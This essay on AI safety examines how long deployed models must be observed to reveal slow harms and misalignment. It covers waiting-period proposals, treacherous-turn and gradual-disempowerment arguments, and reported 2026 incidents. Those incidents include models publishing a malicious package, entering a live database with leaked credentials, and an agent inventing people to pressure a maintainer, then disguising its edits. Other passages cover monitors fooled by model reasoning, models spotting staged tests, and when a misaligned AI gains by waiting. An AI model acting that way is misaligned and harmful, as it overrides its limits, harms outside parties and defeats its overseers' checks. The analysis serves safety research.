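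A standing panel of volunteers who moved to each new model as it came out would always include people with more than a year of exposure to AI models. The panel could reveal harms caused by traits all the models share, such as constant availability and fluent flattery. Harms specific to the newest model would still take time to appear, because exposure to that model begins only when it is released.

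### Fixed times

Some experiments, however, may have a minimum length. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists limits on what intelligence alone can achieve, including the speed of the outside world and the difficulty of changing people's habits and institutions. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, which limits how quickly experiments on them can finish. Amodei still argued that medicine could move very fast, and he expected AI to get around many such limits in time, for instance by designing better experiments. His point about fixed speeds applies at least as strongly to friendships and working habits as to cells.

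Some evidence also suggests that AI helps least where answers come slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that a computer can check success in those fields immediately. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. When METR asked models to invent new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of them useful. Models may improve at this, but for now the optimists' case rests more on reading and repetition than on AI designing better tests for slow harm.

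The two positions mostly disagree about how much of the wait is onset delay. The evidence on delusions supports the optimists, and so does the case of rofecoxib, where the supposed 18-month delay may have been mostly a shortage of cases and a reluctance to see them. Nobody has measured the onset delay for lost skills and displaced friendships, the harms for which a long delay is most plausible.

### How far AI moves during a year of observation

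While researchers wait, the systems change. METR measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. By the latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, it doubles every 3.6 months. Over 12 months of observation it would therefore grow by a factor of

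2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

The doubling time is fairly robust. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. That puts yearly growth somewhere between eightfold and thirteenfold.

The practical meaning of a tenfold rise is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI's staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed, which also grew much more slowly between June and October.

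Even with slower growth, a year-old finding would describe a product that people used differently. A firm that let last year's agent draft invoices might let this year's agent pay them. An experiment on how carefully owners check drafts would be a poor guide to how carefully they check payments.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would catch

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would slow this cycle by making a company wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", between training a much more capable model and using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The passage, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, restricts only this use of the model and does not mention release to the public.

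How much anyone could learn during the wait depends on whether the public can use the model. If they can, a 90-day wait would provide 90 days of real-world use, and any flaw found in that time would be kept from influencing the next model. The wait would not protect the people using the model in the meantime. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter scheme, in which a company's staff could use a new model only for safety tests until a fixed number of days had passed. That would prevent more harm inside the company, but there would be no ordinary use in which slow failures could develop.

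The table estimates what researchers would find after waits of different lengths if people used the model normally. It assumes that the rare fault occurs once in 200,000 uses and that the service handles 10,000 uses a day. The agent is assumed to summarise its records twice a day, with each summary keeping a given instruction 98 per cent of the time. To measure harms that build up in people, researchers are assumed to follow 25,000 users and 25,000 non-users, with the effect reaching 0.1 standard deviations after a year.

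| Failure | Chance of detection in 14 days | In 60 days | In 90 days | In nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fault | 50% | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Instruction lost from an agent's summaries | 43% | 91% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Harm that grows steadily from the first day | 6% | 45% | 79% | Over 99% |
| Harm that begins after six months | 0% | 0% | 0% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that somebody is looking for the failure and recognises it. If OpenAI's agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal on the first day of a 60-day wait, the company would have discovered the breach six days before the wait ended, and the Australians would have heard about it only after the wait was over. A harm that appears only after a whole profession changes its habits, such as employers learning to distrust cover letters, would not show up even during the nine-month wait.

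Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment and says it may extend the period. In a critique, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. A failure that takes four months to surface in the first generation would appear only after the last generation existed, unless training added enough time to make up the difference.

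Lifland considers waiting periods promising but wants longer ones. Under the model Lifland uses, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up throughout, by about two weeks. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The same six weeks helped the company fix thousands of security issues, so a pause can help a lot with repairs even when it does almost nothing for observation.

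Others have suggested waiting periods closer to the time slow failures take to appear. annawang would start at ten days and possibly raise the minimum to 90, because more capable models show problems with memory, long tasks and groups of agents that are harder to trigger in a short test. The same post cites a proposal from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, that only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier should assist AI research. That would be long enough for a harm that takes six months to appear, provided that people had been using the model since its training ended and somebody had been monitoring them.

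If only one company kept to a nine-month lag, it would do its research with models far behind its competitors'. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary and would probably require an agreement between the United States and China.

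## Whether catastrophic misalignment would surface slowly

Waiting longer helps only if the failure would appear during the extra time. Catastrophic misalignment is misalignment that leads AI systems to kill very many people or permanently take control from humanity, and researchers disagree about whether it would appear in that time. Some expect it to happen without warning. Others expect a loss of control so gradual that nobody can say when it happened, or a run of smaller failures that gives people time to react.

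### Three patterns of risk over time

The rule of three applies to risks that stay constant from one use to the next, so each month of use without a disaster lowers the upper limit on the probability of one.

Other risks rise the longer a system is in use, as with an agent whose memory collects errors. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each run for six months without a serious failure. The chance that a copy fails within six months is then probably below 0.3 per cent, but the test can't show whether the monthly risk is level or rising. If it stays level, the chance over a full year is below 0.6 per cent. If it grows with the square of time, the total grows with the cube, so doubling the period multiplies it by eight and the limit becomes 2.4 per cent.

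A conditional risk is zero until something specific happens. In the case that worries researchers most, the condition is power. Suppose a model pursues an aim its developers did not intend, can work out that they would retrain it if they knew, and behaves exactly like a safe model until it could succeed against them. Call this a conditional defector, and suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is one. After a clean record, Bayes' rule gives

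P(defector) = 0.1 × L / (0.1 × L + 0.9)

where L is the probability that a defector would produce the same clean record. (A safe model produces it with certainty.) If a defector behaves exactly like a safe model, L is 1 and the answer is 0.1, whether the record covers a hundred uses or a hundred billion. Forecasting by extrapolation fails too, because there are no small failure probabilities to extrapolate from.

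The result changes if a defector sometimes reveals itself. The table shows how far the 10 per cent falls after two numbers of uses with no sign of defection. A service with 100 million uses a day would reach the larger number in a month.

| Chance per use that a defector gives itself away | After 3 million clean uses | After 3 billion clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.55% | Almost 0% |
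| 1 in 1 billion | 10.0% | 0.55% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Never | 10% | 10% |

The largest chatbots are used so widely that even very rare slips would surface, provided that somebody recognised them. Much of the dispute about sudden failure is over whether a dangerous model would slip at all.

Discarding models that misbehave in ordinary use doesn't remove the ones that behave well throughout it. Suppose that of 100 models a company might train, 80 are safe, ten misbehave openly and ten are conditional defectors. Ordinary use exposes the ten that misbehave openly, and the company discards them. The chance that a model is misaligned falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, but all the remaining risk comes from models that further use won't expose.

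### The argument for sudden failure

The best-known account of a conditional failure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his scenario, driverless trucks and military drones have fewer accidents as engineers make them smarter, so people conclude, from real data, that smarter AI is safer. Then a research team tests a far more capable system in a sealed environment, where its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. The team releases it, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes, "without warning or provocation", once it is strong enough.

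Bostrom describes several routes to the treacherous turn, some of which would fool even an observer who was watching for it. An AI might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to give the next system a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it trusted its successor more.

Catastrophic misalignment could surface late even if the AI isn't deceptive early on. Suppose developers give an AI the goal of making their sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving good advice and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Until then, nobody could find a hidden plan because the AI doesn't have one.

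Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on a similar division. They use "Before" for the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist its developers' attempts to change it, and "After" for the period when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that developers have to do their alignment work Before, and that this work has to hold After, in conditions where they could never test it.

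The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares testing an AI before it can overpower people to testing whether a colleague named Bob would make a good dictator. You could make him mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abused his power, but he would face a different choice once he commanded the army and his neighbours could no longer overpower him. Readers quote the supplement in the discussion under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

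Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, when they understand their machine thoroughly. They think AI researchers lack that understanding. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated, fragile formula to turn each unit's input into its output, until researchers found that a very simple one works much better. He expects the first critical attempt at alignment to rely on the equivalent of the fragile formula.

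Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. By definition, a failure at that point would allow no correction, but this doesn't show that failure is likely. Carlsmith points out that people got the moon landing right at the first attempt by learning from similar, lower-stakes settings. Similarly, a reader in the discussion of Barak's post remarks that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia. The existence of a critical moment doesn't settle whether conditions before it are similar enough to those after it to learn from.

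Buck Shlegeris makes a stronger objection to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But by the time anyone builds it, researchers may have spent years working with much more powerful systems than today's and seen many of them take harmful actions. Shlegeris thinks the book barely addresses whether this would change the outcome. A review in Lawfare also says that one of the questions the book leaves open is what happens before the first superhuman AI.

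The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Defenders of the book say that today's alignment work is insufficient, which is a more moderate claim than calling it irrelevant. MacAskill replies that this makes it hard to be confident that no amount of such work could be enough, given more time and help from AI. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent and leans towards the lower end. Even the lower figures are high for an irreversible catastrophe.

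### The argument for slow failure

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that catastrophe would begin with a surprise attack. *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A company can learn to persuade voters by trying many messages and counting votes, but it can't learn to help voters decide wisely this way because nobody can score the result soon afterwards. Machine learning makes organisations much better at pursuing the first kind of goal than the second.

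Christiano expects easily measured results to become a worse guide to what people want. Police forces could lower the number of complaints by hiding their failures, and companies could raise their profits by manipulating customers. For a while, people would notice each problem and patch it. As the system grew more complex, they would need AI to find and repair the faults, and would have to judge that AI by easily measured results too. People might also be getting richer, so experts could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people recognise that things have gone badly wrong.

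Christiano's second scenario starts slowly and ends suddenly. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, and these would score well because being useful is a good way to gain it. They would behave well until so much depended on automation that people could not recover from many systems failing at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off a chain of failures. Better safety work could reduce the warning, because if developers stop every small failure early, there may be no medium-sized failure to persuade governments to act.

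In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that a catastrophe could develop slowly, without hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that changes in one area speed up changes in others. For example, companies that depend less on workers might lobby for laws that suit them, which would weaken workers further. They think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

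In an interview published by Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. The comparison supports the claim that a powerful group can lose its position gradually, but it gives less support to the claim that the result would be catastrophic, since the aristocrats' descendants mostly lived well in the society that replaced theirs. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson praises one argument that the case of AI may differ. Until now, cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, for the cultures themselves to survive. That constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete.

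Critics can reply that people don't need jobs to keep an income or a vote. Households could own shares in AI companies, and governments could tax those companies and distribute the money. This would work only if people kept enough political power to protect the arrangement once they were no longer needed, and whether they would is the point in dispute.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people lose influence to AI, pointing out that they assume AI keeps improving without a break. Mass unemployment would be hard to overlook, and voters might interrupt AI progress long before they lost the power to do so. In the pathway described in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic needs. Governments already track jobs and incomes, so this version would be slow but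 visible.

The milder losses are harder to measure. A statistics office could track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, and a steady fall in either would be an early sign. But the office could not tell from either figure at what level people would no longer be able to reverse the change. Slow failure of this kind follows the rising pattern, so ten tolerable years would be little evidence that the twentieth will be tolerable too.

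### The argument that misalignment would show early

Barak, an alignment researcher, accepts that AI could eventually become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but expects many visible failures first. Companies release a sequence of models and trust each with longer and more important work. Barak compares AI to Bob, who would serve as an intern, a manager, a mayor and a provincial governor before anyone made him dictator. Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly in every job while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks a tendency to act covertly would change gradually between model generations and cause increasingly large real-world harm. If people ignored it, he says, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

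Critics in the same discussion doubt that the case for iterative deployment extends to the worst failures. Developers can fix the scheming they catch and improve their monitoring each time, but the decisive test of that monitoring comes only when a model really could take over. A capable AI would also see that acting too early is a poor strategy. One reader thinks, however, that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of success might still try if it expected more powerful AIs to replace it soon.

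Whether a misaligned model would gain by acting early depends on whether later models would share its aims. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10 per cent chance of success if it acts now, that a later model will have a 95 per cent chance, and that a failed attempt would lead developers to remove the problem for good. If the later model has a probability q of pursuing the same aim, waiting succeeds with probability 0.95q, which is better than acting now whenever q is above about 0.105. A model that expected its successors to have different aims would have reason to act early, which would give people a warning. But even a modest chance that a successor would share its aims would favour waiting, as in Bostrom's story of the AI that accepts being shut down.

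The calculation applies to a system that plans well and cares only about the eventual result. A less consistent system would probably reveal its misalignment, as Barak expects. Early warnings therefore seem likely for most kinds of misalignment, including some dangerous ones, and least likely for the kind that most concerns Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

### The 2026 intrusions as a test

Real incidents now provide a partial test. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an alignment assessment of four cases in which its models broke into real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a target machine. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

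In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious software package under a name the target's user was likely to install. It spent most of the session getting past the registration checks of PyPI, the public library where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

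The model repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and called the behaviour reckless.

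The history gives Barak's view some support. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults before. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. The intrusions showed the same faults on a larger scale but fell well short of catastrophe. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

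But the warning reached Anthropic only because a rare condition occurred. Its pre-release audits had not found misalignment this severe, and it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found seven runs this serious, or one in 69 million. The figure in the simulation was 82 per cent, so a behaviour can be almost absent from the record and still be likely once its condition is met. Neither number is a rate for ordinary use, since the transcripts came from many models and the simulation was designed to provoke harm.

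Recognition was also slow. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out one intrusion in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company described three of the cases and judged them closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It revised that judgment in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. For about six weeks, then, it had explained the failures away, as Barak had worried people might.

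In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between copies and no goals beyond the assigned task. This counts against the idea that these models were biding their time, since a model carefully hiding its intentions would be unlikely to break into companies and leave a full transcript. The finding is much weaker evidence about later models, and it doesn't cover everything Mythos 5 did that summer.

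The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, had a separate incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. After someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

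So the finding of no concealment applies only to Anthropic's four cases, not to the model in general. The agent in the British test deceived outsiders to finish its task, which is different from hiding a long-term aim from its developers, and AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed the people were real. The deception was also visible early, as security staff noticed unusual traffic within three days of the first such action and stopped the tests within an hour.

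Anthropic's experiments with monitors are less reassuring. One monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A model may therefore escape detection without planning to.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on waiting

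If clean use can't rule out a model that defects only under certain conditions, researchers need tests in which such a model would behave differently from a safe one. One way is to create the conditions artificially, as Anthropic did when it replayed parts of the intrusions and changed one detail at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it knew was real, and the replays showed that its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. It acted against the company's system in 69 per cent of the replays, and in 67 per cent when the researchers added a record showing a long-established business. The figure fell to 23 per cent when they added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit instruction.

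The same method gave a worse result for Mythos 5. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to say it was real but hardly changed what it did, and only an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Such experiments take hours instead of months, and they can show what a dangerous behaviour depends on. The condition that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind is harder to test, because researchers would have to convince a very capable model that it could really take over.

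Models can also recognise when a temptation is staged. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. It is unclear whether they would have done the same in a real one.

Repeating tests helps less if models can recognise them. Suppose a staged test catches a conditional defector 30 per cent of the time and never flags a safe model. If ten such tests were independent, a defector would have a 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent, chance of passing them all, and passing would lower a model's chance of being a defector from 10 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. If half of all defectors recognise every test and behave safely, a defector has about a 51 per cent chance of passing all ten, and passing lowers a model's chance of being a defector only to 5.4 per cent. An eleventh test of the same kind would barely lower it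 further.

Developers can check a test by deliberately training a model to misbehave. Anthropic simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, based on an incident involving OpenAI's systems. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. The test can evidently detect some misaligned models, but this one misbehaved openly, so the result doesn't show that the test would catch a model that was hiding its aims.

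Tests can miss real differences too. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without this practice did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now thinks leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned.

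Researchers can also examine a model's internals, which doesn't rely on what the model chooses to do or say. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short written explanations. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the explanation contained a signal that they were real. This hints that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. But the tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. Its researchers still put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, although a deceptive model could falsify these most easily.

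Better tools would help most if their mistakes were unrelated to those of behavioural tests. In the example above, suppose an internal check caught half of all defectors, including half of those that recognise every test, with no false alarms. A model that passed the tests and the check would then have a 2.8 per cent chance of being a defector, down from 5.4. Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI would still pass, because it would not yet have formed a plan that the check could find.

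In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that such research has a drawback, because the understanding developers need to direct an AI also shows them how to make it more capable. Alignment may therefore always lag behind. Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether a detection rate measured today would apply to a system capable of taking over. Researchers can measure how often a tool catches models they have deliberately misaligned, but a system that capable may have internals unlike any they have studied. In that case, the assumed 50 per cent would be a guess.
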